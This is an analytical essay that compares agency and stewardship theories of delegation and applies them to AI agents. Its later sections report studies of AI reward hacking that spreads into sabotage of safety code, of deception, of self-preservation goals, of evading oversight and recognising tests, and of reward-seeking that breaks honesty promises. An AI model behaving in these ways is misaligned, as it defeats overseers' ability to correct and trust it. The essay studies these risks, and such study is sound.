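# Stewardship theory and agency theory as frames for trusting AI agents

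## The two theories and the choice between them

Agency theory and stewardship theory describe what happens when one party gives another a task and some power to decide how to do it. The principal is the party who delegates, such as a company's shareholders or a client who lets a lawyer run a case. Agency theory comes from economics and treats the delegate as a self-interested agent who pursues private goals wherever these differ from the principal's. Management researchers later developed stewardship theory in response. It holds that some delegates are stewards, people who value the principal's or the organisation's goals for their own sake and serve them without compulsion.

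The two theories lead to opposite advice. A principal with a self-interested agent should use control-based governance, which means monitoring, incentives, limits on authority and penalties. Trust-based governance, in which the principal relies on the delegate's values, grants wide discretion and checks lightly, should work better with a steward. Both theories were developed with company executives in mind, but anyone who gives work to an AI agent (an AI system that plans and acts on someone's behalf) faces the same kind of choice. So does a public deciding how far to rely on the good intentions of the companies that build such systems.

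### Agency theory

The standard statement of agency theory is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages someone to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to them. If both parties maximise their own utility, there is good reason to expect that the delegate will sometimes put their own interests ahead of the principal's. The principal can limit this divergence with incentives and monitoring. The delegate can also spend money to reassure the principal, for example by guaranteeing compensation for certain harms, which Jensen and Meckling called bonding. Past some point, an extra dollar spent on these measures prevents less than a dollar of harm, so some divergence remains. They called its cost the residual loss, and the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss "agency costs".

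A related measure is agency loss, the amount by which the principal's returns fall short of what they would be if the principal acted directly. The comparison is with a principal who has the time and skill to do the job. Real principals delegate because they lack one or the other, so a positive agency loss does not show that delegating was a mistake. Jensen and Meckling similarly argued that a manager's failure to maximise the firm's value is consistent with efficiency.

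Suppose a founder owns a whole company and spends $1,000 of its money on a grander office. The founder bears the full $1,000. If the founder first sells 40% of the shares, the same office costs the founder $600 and the outside shareholders $400, so the founder gains by buying it if they value it at more than $600. Even an honest founder has this incentive. Outside investors can foresee this and will pay less for the shares. The founder therefore bears the expected cost at the time of sale and has a reason to invite supervision in order to get a better price. Jensen and Meckling used this reasoning to explain why firms voluntarily supply accounts to investors and why managers themselves hire independent auditors.

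What should the principal do? TheoryHub's *Agency Theory*, a reference article from Newcastle University, gives two broad responses: watch the delegate's behaviour, or tie rewards to outputs that the principal can observe. Under a well-designed incentive scheme, the delegate's best move for private reasons is also the best move for the principal. Each response has an obvious weak point. Monitoring needs an overseer who can tell good conduct from bad, and incentive pay needs a decent measure of results. (Jensen and Meckling used "monitoring" more widely than most people do, so that it covers budget restrictions, operating rules and pay policy as well as observation.)

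The measurement problem can be bad enough to change which managers a principal should want. In the model of *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), a manager divides a fixed resource between two activities, profits and impact, one of which is measured better than the other. Only the manager sees how productive each activity is, and a contract can reward only the imperfect measure of performance. The owner can then do better with a manager who does not simply share the owner's objective. Pay tied to a measure pulls resources toward whatever the measure captures, and a manager who cares about impact for its own sake moves some of them back. This is still agency theory, since it relies on hidden information and incentive contracts. It is not a model of stewardship, because the useful manager's goals differ somewhat from the owner's. But it has the owner select managers partly for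 their motives, whereas simpler models only have the owner constrain those motives.

Jensen and Meckling thought the agency problem was extremely general. They found it in universities, unions, government bureaus and even the co-authoring of their own paper. They opened the paper with a passage from Adam Smith, who argued that company directors manage other people's money and so look after it carelessly, like "the stewards of a rich man". Smith's steward is negligent, but fifteen years later stewardship theory used the word in the opposite sense.

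### The 1991 theory and the question of who chairs the board

The choice between the two theories arose in a dispute about company boards. A board of directors appoints the chief executive officer (CEO), sets their pay and can dismiss them. In many American companies the CEO also chaired the board, an arrangement known as CEO duality. According to agency theory, this is a bad idea because it puts the CEO in charge of their own supervisors.

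Donaldson and Davis (1991), in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory*, argued that shareholders do better when one person is both CEO and chair of the board. They assumed that executives by and large want to do a good job, so boards have no general motivation problem to solve. Results then depend on whether the company's structure lets the executive act, which makes the argument less about motive than the word "stewardship" suggests. A CEO who is also chair has clear, undivided authority, and everyone inside and outside the company knows who is in charge. Splitting the posts makes rivalry and delay more likely and, on their assumption, prevents no misconduct.

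They tested this by comparing US companies whose CEO also chaired the board with companies that had a separate chair. Return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the shareholders' stake, was higher on average in the first group. The difference in their other measure, the gain in shareholders' wealth, was not statistically significant.

The agency prediction failed in this sample, and the stewardship prediction got partial support. Return on equity is an unreliable measure of how well a company is run, because a company can raise it by borrowing more without running its business any better. The null result on shareholder wealth is also hard to interpret. If investors already knew who chaired each board, share prices would have reflected any advantage before the measurement began.

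The larger difficulty is causal. The study is cross-sectional, so it compares different companies and does not follow the same company through a change of structure. Boards do not assign the chair at random. Jayaraman, Nanda and Ryan (2021), in *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality*, studied firms that "pass the baton", meaning that the board watches how a new CEO performs before adding the title of chair. In such firms, good performance leads to the combined post, and a cross-sectional comparison would show the pattern that Donaldson and Davis found even if holding both posts did nothing for results. The two groups may also have differed in size, age or debt. Even if the effect were causal, it would show only that concentrated authority helps. That is compatible with a self-interested CEO whose large shareholding supplies the incentive, and the study did not measure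 what the executives wanted.

Other researchers soon got different results. In *CEO duality and organizational performance*, Rechner and Dalton (1991) followed 141 corporations over six years and found that those with an independent chair consistently outperformed the others on several measures. Six years of data make a chance result less likely, but these companies had also chosen their own structures, so the independent chair may not have caused the better performance here either.

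Boyd (1995), in *CEO duality and firm performance*, proposed that both camps were partly right. Across 192 firms in 12 industries, both the direction and the size of the relationship between duality and performance varied with the industry's environment. Boyd hypothesized that combining the two posts improves performance when resources are scarce, markets are volatile and competition is complex, because a quick, unified response is then worth more than the extra checking. In calm conditions, a powerful CEO has less to do, and the risk of abuse matters more.

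Mohammadi, Basir and Lööf (2015), in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance Revisited*, repeated the analysis on 11,474 Swedish firms, with data on chairs from 2005 to 2009. Firms whose CEO also chaired the board performed better overall, and the strength of the link again varied with the environment. They measured return on assets two years after recording who held the chair, and they controlled for the CEO's education, experience and ownership and for recent changes of CEO. This makes the baton-passing explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a firm that did well before the promotion may keep doing well after it. The sample also included firms with barely more than ten employees, which are very different from large American corporations with dispersed shareholders.

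Boyd's position seems the most reasonable. Whether to concentrate authority depends on circumstances, and the board-chair studies provide only limited evidence on whether executives are stewards.

Donaldson and Davis conjectured that managers may act as stewards in ordinary times and become self-interested when something threatens their position, such as a takeover bid. A takeover can pay shareholders well and still put the CEO out of a job, so their interests can conflict. If they are right, the same person can fit stewardship theory for ten years and agency theory in the eleventh. A long clean record would then be weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come entirely from years in which the manager gave up nothing by being loyal. Their comparison of board structures could not test this conjecture.

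### The 1997 model

In *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management*, Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson (1997) asked what makes someone a steward, a question the earlier paper had mostly assumed away. In their model, a manager chooses whether to act as a steward or an agent, and the choice depends on the manager's psychology and the situation.

There are three main psychological factors. The first is intrinsic motivation, where the reward is achievement, growth or the work itself rather than pay and promotion. The second is identification, where the manager adopts the organisation's aims and feels its failures as their own. The third is the kind of power the manager relies on. Stewardship goes with personal power, which comes from expertise and other people's respect, while agency relationships go with institutional power, which comes from holding a position with the authority to reward and punish.

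The situational factors concern management and culture. Control-oriented managers respond to risk and uncertainty with closer supervision, while involvement-oriented managers respond with participation, shared information and trust. The 1997 model links stewardship to the involvement-oriented approach. It also links stewardship to collectivist rather than individualist cultures, meaning those in which people define themselves by group membership, and to low power distance, where people do not readily accept large inequalities of power and so principals and managers deal with each other more as equals.

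Krzeminska and Zeyen (2016), in *A Stewardship Cost Perspective on the Governance of Delegation Relationships*, restated these factors and found the research built on them rather disappointing. Most studies do not separate the psychological part of stewardship from the situational part. Their measures also vary a great deal. Some researchers measure stewardship by a firm's attention to its customers, which others reject as a poor fit. Krzeminska and Zeyen judged the evidence for better performance under stewardship far from conclusive.

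The stewardship model is closer to Jensen and Meckling's than it can appear, because a steward can still be a utility maximiser. Krzeminska and Zeyen describe stewards as tying their own utility to that of others. If stewards exist, agency theory is wrong to infer that someone who maximises utility will diverge from the principal, because that depends on what the person values.

Sharing the principal's goals does not make a steward competent, and even an entirely loyal steward can lose the principal a lot of money by being wrong. Krzeminska and Zeyen cited earlier work on how stewardship relationships fail through groupthink, rigidity, and escalating commitment to a course that is not working.

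Management style is one of the situational factors, and the principal partly chooses it. A principal who installs heavy controls may therefore help produce the self-interest that the controls were meant to contain. Experiments have tested whether control weakens good motives.

### The choice matrix

The 1997 paper included a two-by-two table, the choice matrix, that shows what happens when the principal and the manager each choose an agency or a stewardship relationship. The version below adds invented payoffs for the principal.

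| | Manager acts as a steward | Manager acts as a self-interested agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal trusts** | Mutual stewardship: the highest potential performance (10) | The manager exploits the principal's trust (0) |
| **Principal controls** | Control frustrates the manager, who feels betrayed (5) | Mutual agency: the lowest potential costs (6) |

Two of the cells are stable. In mutual stewardship, both sides want the same thing and neither does much policing. In mutual agency, both sides expect self-interest and the controls are suited to it, so the principal gets a tolerable result with few surprises.

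Problems arise when the theory a principal acts on doesn't fit the manager. The 1997 paper compares trusting a self-interested agent to "turning the hen house over to the fox". The opposite error, controlling a steward as if they were self-interested, is easier to miss. *Coexisting Agency and Stewardship Governance in Family Firms* (Madison et al., 2017) draws on earlier research to argue that monitoring can offend stewards and narrow people's attention to individual goals at the expense of cooperation. The principal then sees a manager who has stopped making an effort, and may well take that as proof that the controls were necessary.

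Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison fits only in part, because with the payoffs above, the principal's best choice depends on the manager. The principal does better by trusting a steward (10 against 5) and by controlling a self-interested agent (6 against 0), but doesn't know which kind of manager they are dealing with.

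That turns the matrix into a decision under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the manager is a steward. Trust yields 10 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 10*p*. Control has an expected payoff of 5*p* + 6(1 − *p*), which is 6 − *p*. Trust has the higher expected payoff when *p* exceeds 6/11, or about 55%, so a principal who thinks the odds are even should choose control.

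The threshold depends on how much the principal gains by trusting a steward instead of controlling one (here 10 − 5 = 5) and how much the principal loses by trusting a self-interested agent instead of controlling one (here 6 − 0 = 6). It equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Much of the disagreement between the theories can therefore be described as a disagreement about these two quantities. If control barely bothers a steward, so that a controlled steward yields 8 instead of 5, the gain from trust shrinks to 2 and the threshold rises to 6/8, or 75%. Someone who believes this should require a much higher probability that an agent is a steward before trusting it, even if their estimate of how common stewards are stays the same.

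At even odds, control yields 5.5 on average and trust yields 5. A principal who could identify the manager's type for certain would trust the stewards and control the rest, averaging 8. A perfect test would therefore be worth up to 2.5, but actual tests are costly and far from perfect. Krzeminska and Zeyen pointed out that motives are hidden and easy to disguise, and that employers have established signals for skill and education but few for intentions. Their example is Dialogue Social Enterprise, a German organisation that franchises exhibitions where blind guides lead visitors through darkness. Its founder, Andreas Heinecke, tells prospective franchisees the most unpleasant facts at the first meetings to put off anyone who is not there for the mission. Getting from first contact to a signed contract takes about two years on average. The organisation has grown by roughly one outlet a year,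 and this slow growth is a major drawback of selecting stewards so carefully.

The arithmetic also simplifies in the same ways as the table. Martin and Butler (2017), in *Agent and stewardship behavior*, placed CEOs on a continuum between the two types, which is surely more accurate than two categories. *When Agents Become Stewards* criticizes stewardship theory as static because it looks at the relationship at a single moment, whereas people learn from each dealing with one another and can change. On that view, the principal's own conduct will change *p*, so the principal is not estimating a fixed fact about the manager.

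Requiring the principal to pick one row is a further simplification. Madison and colleagues surveyed the CEO, a family employee and a non-family employee in each of 77 family firms, and treated control and involvement as separate variables. Self-interested behaviour was highest where involvement was high and control low, as the image of the fox suggests. It was lowest, and the firms performed best, where both were high, although the researchers had predicted the least self-interested behaviour under high control and low involvement. In these firms, supervision and trust seem to have worked better together than either did alone, but 77 family firms are a narrow sample, and relatives who work together have ties that most principals and delegates lack.

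## Should AI agents be controlled as self-interested or trusted as stewards?

Someone who asks an AI agent to run an online shop delegates a task and gives the agent considerable discretion, which is enough to start applying either agency theory or stewardship theory. Most work that applies these theories to AI uses agency theory. Very little uses stewardship theory by name, and at least one critic thinks agency theory doesn't apply to AI at all.

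### The case for control

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines the economics of agency with the common law of agency, the judge-made rules for people who act on others' behalf. Its main example is a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000.

This user has an information problem both before and after delegating. Beforehand, the user will find it hard to know whether a general-purpose assistant can do such a specialised job. Afterwards, the user can see the profit but may not be able to tell whether the AI agent misled customers to get it. The law requires human delegates to tell their principals important facts. Applying that duty to an AI agent would require a reliable way to establish what the system "knows", which researchers don't yet have.

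The instruction also doesn't specify a platform, a group of customers or acceptable marketing methods, and no user could list every forbidden shortcut in advance. With human delegates, the law fills such gaps with a duty of loyalty, which bars a delegate from exploiting ambiguities in the instructions for private benefit. Kolt also discusses building AI agents that are uncertain about what their principals want and so ask more questions, although answering them takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

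Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest. But even an agent that doesn't pursue self-interest can cause agency loss for its principal. It might use a user's confidential information to write personalised advertising or train a new model, and most of the companies that build these systems are private firms with their own commercial interests.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes a stronger claim about motives. It cites evidence that AI agents built on large language models acquire their own goals, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people or other AI agents to pursue them. A standard agency problem involves hidden information and conflicting goals, and the paper finds both when a person delegates to an AI agent and when one AI agent delegates to another.

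In *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025) turned the agency view into LLM ATLAS, a procedure for organisations that adopt language models. When an organisation is choosing a model or training data, the danger is hidden characteristics, such as a bias nobody has noticed. The supplier can publish documentation and test scores, and the organisation can run its own tests, including inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Once training starts, the danger is hidden actions. Kaltenpoth and Müller recommend incentives during training and monitoring during use, for example by a second model that checks the first one's answers. They built the procedure from existing literature reviews and did not test whether organisations that follow it get better results.

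Kaltenpoth and Müller give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of an incentive, and compare it to paying project managers a bonus when users are satisfied. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes highly ranked answers more likely. The comparison overlooks that training changes the model itself, whereas a bonus gives a manager a new reason to do good work without changing what the manager wants. A developer therefore has some power to shape the delegate's character, which employers mostly lack, and could in principle build a steward. But the training rewards what evaluators notice, so it could also produce a model that is only good at appearing loyal.

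### Why the usual controls may fail

Kolt doubts that the standard remedies will work well on AI agents. Incentive pay is the clearest case, because an AI agent has no obvious use for a salary or shares. A developer could try to build an agent that cared about its own money, but this would create the conflict of interest that incentive pay is supposed to manage. Incentives also do little to fix failures of competence, which are common in AI agents. A customer service agent that misstates the refund policy, for example, may not know it.

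Monitoring is difficult when a system acts much faster than people can follow, and checking every step removes most of the benefit of delegating. Kolt considers using other AI systems as monitors promising but risky, because they may have the same faults as the systems they watch and people may rely on them too much. Penalties also work poorly. A fine doesn't deter a system that doesn't value money, and a system that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Even a system that doesn't resist may be expensive to switch off once a business depends on it.

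More basically, the principal may not understand what monitoring turns up. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, notes that in the standard model a principal who pays for an audit can interpret the results. With an AI agent, the decision rule is hidden. Engineers can record everything the system computed and still be unable to explain its decision in human terms. Asking the AI agent for an explanation may help, but the explanation is another output of the same opaque process. Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh such risks.

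One of Brunnermeier's examples also shows how control can prevent good decisions. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and experts later worked out why. A human supervisor with the power to veto moves might well have blocked it.

None of this makes trust safer, because a principal who can't interpret an AI agent well enough to monitor it will also struggle to establish that it is a steward.

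### What economic models say about AI risk

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that agency theory does not imply that more capable AI agents will be more dangerous. He was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described how people might gradually lose control of the future. In that scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as reported profits or low complaint counts, and some of them seek influence for its own sake.

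Hanson took this to be a prediction of enormous agency failure and found no support for it in agency research. Economists usually model delegates as perfectly rational, which amounts to assuming unlimited intelligence, and the agency losses in these models are typically modest. In Hanson's example, a twelve-year-old monarch needs people to manage the kingdom, and it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable ones. He concluded that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different.

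The models predict modest losses partly because most of them assume that the principal knows every action the delegate could take. Suppose a principal rewards an AI agent for reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and can think of only one way to do it. If a second way would also make the air unbreathable, the contract rewards that too. A model that omits the second way can't be used to estimate how likely such a surprise is, and if a model includes it, the bad result follows almost immediately from the premises.

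Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce the contract, and very few have a principal who reasons less well than the delegate. The example of the young monarch does include that gap in ability, but the monarch's ministers have rivals of roughly equal ability who can expose them or take their jobs. It isn't clear that people would have similar protection from AI agents much more capable than any human, especially if those agents cooperated with one another.

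Agency models measure what a principal loses on the delegated task, but Christiano has said that the scenario doesn't need unusually large losses of this kind. AI systems could gain ordinary amounts of influence from many tasks and later use it against people, outside the relationship that the models describe.

Hanson is right that ability alone doesn't make a delegate act against the principal's interests, and that anyone who expects AI to be a special case should explain why. But the economic literature provides little evidence for or against a catastrophe. It is more useful on ordinary delegation, where it suggests that losses tend to be larger when the principal can't observe the work and smaller when delegates compete.

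### The case for stewardship

Islam, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *The Pandemic of AI Agents*, explicitly apply the 1997 version of stewardship theory to AI. They argue that agency theory assumes self-interest and conflicting goals, whereas AI agents are "devoid of intrinsic self-interest", so developers should build them as "Algorithmic Stewards" that serve the collective good. They propose having each generation of a model audit the next, so that oversight keeps up with machine speed. They also want people to stop treating AI agents as digital personas, so that responsibility for errors stays with the human principal.

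The case for trusting AI agents as stewards has some merit. An AI agent has no family to support or career to protect, and it doesn't want a bigger office. Its developers can also shape its character through training.

However, an agent without self-interest may still not care about the principal's goals. A pocket calculator has no self-interest, and it doesn't care whether a tax return is right. An AI agent trained to increase sales might deceive customers because deception increases sales, even if the agent gains nothing itself. It would be neither selfish nor a steward, and the shop's owner would face the same lawsuits as if it were selfish. The principal needs a delegate whose goals don't conflict with theirs, and selfishness is only one source of conflict. The premise that AI agents lack self-interest is also open to doubt, because researchers have seen models evade oversight in deliberately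 constructed tests.

Islam and colleagues say that developers must engineer stewardship, and do not claim that it follows from an absence of self-interest. In their proposal, an older AI system holds the human-aligned values and audits the newer system to keep it to them, so much depends on the auditor. One advantage of using an older system is that people have had more time to observe it. But it is less capable than the system it audits and may have learned the same faults from similar training. If it misses a flaw, the flawed system becomes the next auditor.

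Auditing is also a form of monitoring, so this proposal puts the steward under supervision. That may be a strength, because in the family firms that Madison and colleagues surveyed, performance was best where control and involvement were both high.

Vaezi (2026) argues in *Rethinking Agency Theory* that applying agency theory to AI is a category error, because the theory presupposes free will and the capacity for responsibility. This objection works well against some uses of the theory. It makes little sense to blame or punish an AI agent as one would a dishonest manager, and treating the system as the responsible party could let its developer or user escape liability.

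Vaezi's objection works less well against agency theory's basic analysis. Agency loss doesn't require free will. It can arise whenever a system selects actions that depart from what the principal wants and the principal can't see this happening. If anything, the objection is a bigger problem for stewardship theory, which relies on managers identifying with their organisation. Whether an AI agent can do that is much less clear than whether its behaviour can diverge from its instructions.

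### Anthropic's mixed approach

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character and values that the company hopes to produce through training. It contains elements of both management theories, though Anthropic did not present it as an application of either. The company wants Claude to have good values and use its own judgement, as one would want from a steward. It also wants Claude to give priority to human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, or resist correction or shutdown.

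The argument for this priority considers four cases.

| | The AI supports human oversight | The AI does not support human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Good values** | Little is lost, though people may sometimes overrule an AI that was right | Things may go well, but only by luck, because nobody could verify the values |
| **Bad values** | People can notice the problem and correct it | Possible catastrophe |

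An AI's support for oversight may prevent a disaster if its values are bad, and does little harm if they are good. That makes it worthwhile as long as people can't tell which is true. An AI with good values should be able to see this too, so it has a reason to accept checks that it may not need.

The choice matrix in the 1997 paper looks similar, but one of its dimensions is the principal's choice between trust and control, while both dimensions in Anthropic's argument describe the AI. Anthropic's argument therefore separates sharing the principal's goals from accepting the principal's authority, which the word "steward" tends to combine. In the matrix, a controlled steward feels betrayed and performs worse. Anthropic hopes for a steward who understands why the principal can't yet extend full trust and who works just as well under supervision.

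Good values might give an AI a motive to resist correction. An AI that cares about how the world goes over the coming decades can do less about it after being retrained or shut down, and the more confident it is in its values, the more harmful a correction will seem. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task would have much less reason to resist.

Anthropic wants Claude to value oversight in its own right, so that its support doesn't depend on being persuaded by the four cases each time. The company also sees dangers in training an AI only to obey, because if it stopped obeying, it would have no other values to restrain it. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to have both good values and a commitment to oversight, so that each is a safeguard if the other fails.

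The value of this double insurance depends on whether its two parts fail independently. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both occur together 0.25% of the time, or once in 400. If the same flaw in training causes both, the figure could be as high as 5%, or once in 20. Full independence seems unlikely because one company instils both qualities in one model using related methods. The worry about long-term goals makes independence even less likely, because it describes how an AI's values could undermine its support for oversight. Anthropic's approach is better than relying on good values alone, but it doesn't replace controls that work whether or not the AI agrees with them.

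### When misplaced trust is very costly

In the earlier worked example, trust was the better choice only if the principal was at least about 55% confident that the agent was a steward. For an AI agent, the self-interested column should include any system whose goals conflict with the principal's, even if those goals aren't selfish.

Suppose that misplaced trust gives the principal a payoff of −1,000, because the AI agent can access, say, a hospital's records or a bank's payment system. The gain from trusting a steward is still 5 (10 instead of 5), but the loss from trusting the wrong system rises to 1,006 (−1,000 instead of 6). The threshold rises to 1,006/1,011, or about 99.5%.

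Suppose also that a steward hardly minds supervision, as Anthropic hopes, so that controlling one yields 9.9. Trusting the steward then gains the principal only 0.1, and the threshold rises to 1,006/1,006.1, or about 99.99%. The principal should keep the controls unless the chance of a conflict is below roughly 1 in 10,000, and a steward that shared the principal's goals and knew these figures would agree. The less an AI steward minds supervision, the weaker the case for removing that supervision.

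Testing can provide that much confidence only if it can catch systems with conflicting goals. A principal who starts at even odds needs evidence that is about 10,000 times more likely to come from a steward than from such a system. If a steward always passes and each independent test catches the other kind of system half the time, 14 clean results in a row are enough. But if that system can recognise tests and behave well in all of them, no number of clean results will help. Brunnermeier makes a related point about models that can tell an evaluation from later use. Donaldson and Davis's conjecture raised the same problem about managers with long clean records.

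These figures assume that control always works, which Kolt gives good reasons to doubt. If control prevents the disaster only nine times in ten, the expected payoff from controlling a system with conflicting goals falls from 6 to −94.6. A principal who is 90% confident of having a steward then expects to lose about 0.5 by delegating with controls and 91 by delegating on trust, so not delegating, which yields zero, is the best option. Imperfect control therefore makes good motives more important, because even with controls, delegation is worthwhile only if the chance of a steward is above about 90.5%.

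The principal can also reduce the stakes by limiting what the AI agent can do. If the agent has a small budget and no access to sensitive records, the worst outcome might be a loss of 50 instead of 1,000. With the other payoffs unchanged, the confidence the principal needs to trust the agent falls from 99.5% to about 92%.

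## What the evidence shows about motives, monitoring and threats

In the worked examples, the choice between trust and control depended on how badly a steward reacts to supervision and how sure the principal can be that the agent is a steward. Researchers have studied both questions in people and, more recently, in AI models. They have also studied whether good conduct continues under threat.

### Does control weaken good motives?

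In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) ran a laboratory game in which a delegate held 120 points and decided how many to pass to a principal. Each point the delegate gave up became two for the principal. Before the delegate chose, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish delegate would pass nothing unless required to, and then only the minimum, so a principal facing only selfish delegates should always impose one.

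Most delegates passed less when the principal imposed a minimum.

| Minimum available to the principal | Average passed when free | Average passed when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

With a minimum of 5, the principal received about 50 points by trusting and 24 by controlling. With a minimum of 20, the two choices were nearly equal, because the higher floor made up for most of the lost goodwill. Weak control was the worst choice because it offended people who would have given more and got little out of those who would have given nothing. Most of the delegates who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

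This is good evidence that control can reduce voluntary effort, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) noted that laboratories in different countries had found different shares of people who dislike control. The laboratories' results also differed on whether the hidden costs of control outweigh its benefits. A minimum payment in a game between strangers is also quite unlike a manager's annual audit.

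The survey of 77 family firms by Madison et al. provides evidence from real workplaces, but its results are hard to interpret. Employees reported how closely the firm's leader monitored them. CEOs rated employees' commitment to the firm as a measure of stewardship, and their lack of productivity as a measure of self-interested behaviour. In the regressions, firms with more control had less self-interested behaviour (standardised coefficient −0.33) and less stewardship (−0.30). On the face of it, control reduced bad conduct and good motives about equally.

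The group averages contradict the second half of that finding. CEOs rated commitment lowest, at 5.12 on a seven-point scale, in firms that combined high involvement with little control, where stewardship theory predicts it should be highest. They rated it highest, at 5.93, in both groups of firms with low involvement. Oddly, commitment also rises strongly with unproductive behaviour in the correlation table (0.69). A reversed commitment scale in the regressions would explain both oddities, though there may be another cause. If the scale was reversed, control was associated with more commitment in these firms. The survey therefore shouldn't count as evidence that control weakens good motives.

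Its result on performance is clearer. CEOs rated their firm's growth against competitors at 5.43 where control and involvement were both high, and between 4.50 and 4.79 in the other groups. Those same firms scored 2.15 on self-interested behaviour, which did not differ significantly from the 2.09 and 1.92 of the two groups with low involvement, so the claim that such behaviour was lowest there is too strong. Only firms with high involvement and little control stood out, at 2.74. All of this comes from a single survey, so unproductive employees may lead firms to change their controls, rather than the other way round.

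For AI models, the closest parallel is Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking. A model that reward hacks earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks with such flaws. It learned the hacks and also became more likely to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it hacked just as much, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

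One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for what it takes to be cheating learns to behave like a cheat in general, and that permission prevents this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes such permission as a partial mitigation that can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

In both studies, behavior depended on what a rule or instruction conveyed. A minimum of 5 points shouldn't have constrained anyone who intended to give 25, yet people gave less because of what it implied about them. In the AI study, the same hacks had different consequences depending on how the instructions described them. But Kosfeld and Falk varied a restriction, whereas Anthropic varied whether the instructions permitted the hacks and did not change the amount of monitoring. The people were also reacting to one principal in one decision,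 while training changed how the model behaved in unrelated tasks.

The AI result is a reason for developers to be careful about what they reward and how they describe it. It doesn't show that supervision makes an AI agent less loyal, or suggest that the model resented being distrusted. Anthropic's hope that Claude will work just as well under supervision needs a separate test.

### Can a steward be recognised?

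The 1997 model implies that a manager's psychology and situation predict whether they behave as a steward. In *An Empirical Test of Stewardship Theory*, Davis, Frankforter and colleagues (2007) surveyed CEOs and directors at 100 listed US companies in a matched-pair design. They found three variables that predicted steward-like behaviour by the CEO, which gives the model some support.

Asking directors as well as CEOs is a sensible precaution, since CEOs have a reason to describe themselves favourably. But directors mostly see conduct, and a self-interested CEO can act loyally for as long as it benefits them. A variable that predicts steward-like behaviour across 100 companies may also be a poor guide to how one candidate will behave.

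Krzeminska and Zeyen describe further difficulties in finding stewards for social franchising. Sincere motives differ, so a franchisee devoted to the clients can still clash with a franchisor devoted to the wider mission. Research suggests that the shortcut of choosing partners who resemble oneself doesn't work. Mistakes are also hard to repair because, on the standard account, stewards respond poorly to both bonuses and monitoring. Families have an advantage in finding stewards because relatives have known one another for years before one hires another.

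Even after a principal finds a steward, managing one has costs. Participation and shared decisions take time, and Krzeminska and Zeyen add that an organisation may grow less and lose some of the savings from standardisation. They illustrated these costs with cases but did not measure them, so their paper doesn't show when a steward is worth the costs.

The same behaviour can come from different motives, and seeing more of it doesn't show which motive is behind it. A manager who works late every night may love the company or may want a promotion. To tell which, the principal needs a situation in which the two motives lead to different actions. Such situations are rare and hard to arrange with people, and going through one changes the manager slightly before the next. A developer can test AI models more easily because it can copy a model, change one belief in each copy and compare what the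 copies do.

Højmark and colleagues did this to study reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores a model's answers, such as automated scoring in training. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows the developers' intentions.

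The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code (call it A) and users preferred another (B). The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The measure is then

gap = (share of answers in style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (share in style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

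A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (For most of their results the researchers used the log-odds of these shares, so that a style which was already very common or very rare could still register a change.)

The documents had to describe two parties with opposing preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models treated it as evidence of what everyone wanted. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership would agree, and adopted that style. With two opposed parties, the method worked on three models whose loyalties the researchers already knew, because they had trained each to please a different party.

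They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. One further test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. Each version broke its promise at the following rates:

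| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the second column, where both versions believed that honesty earned reward, broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that training had made the model more honest. The first column suggests that much of this honesty depended on the reward.

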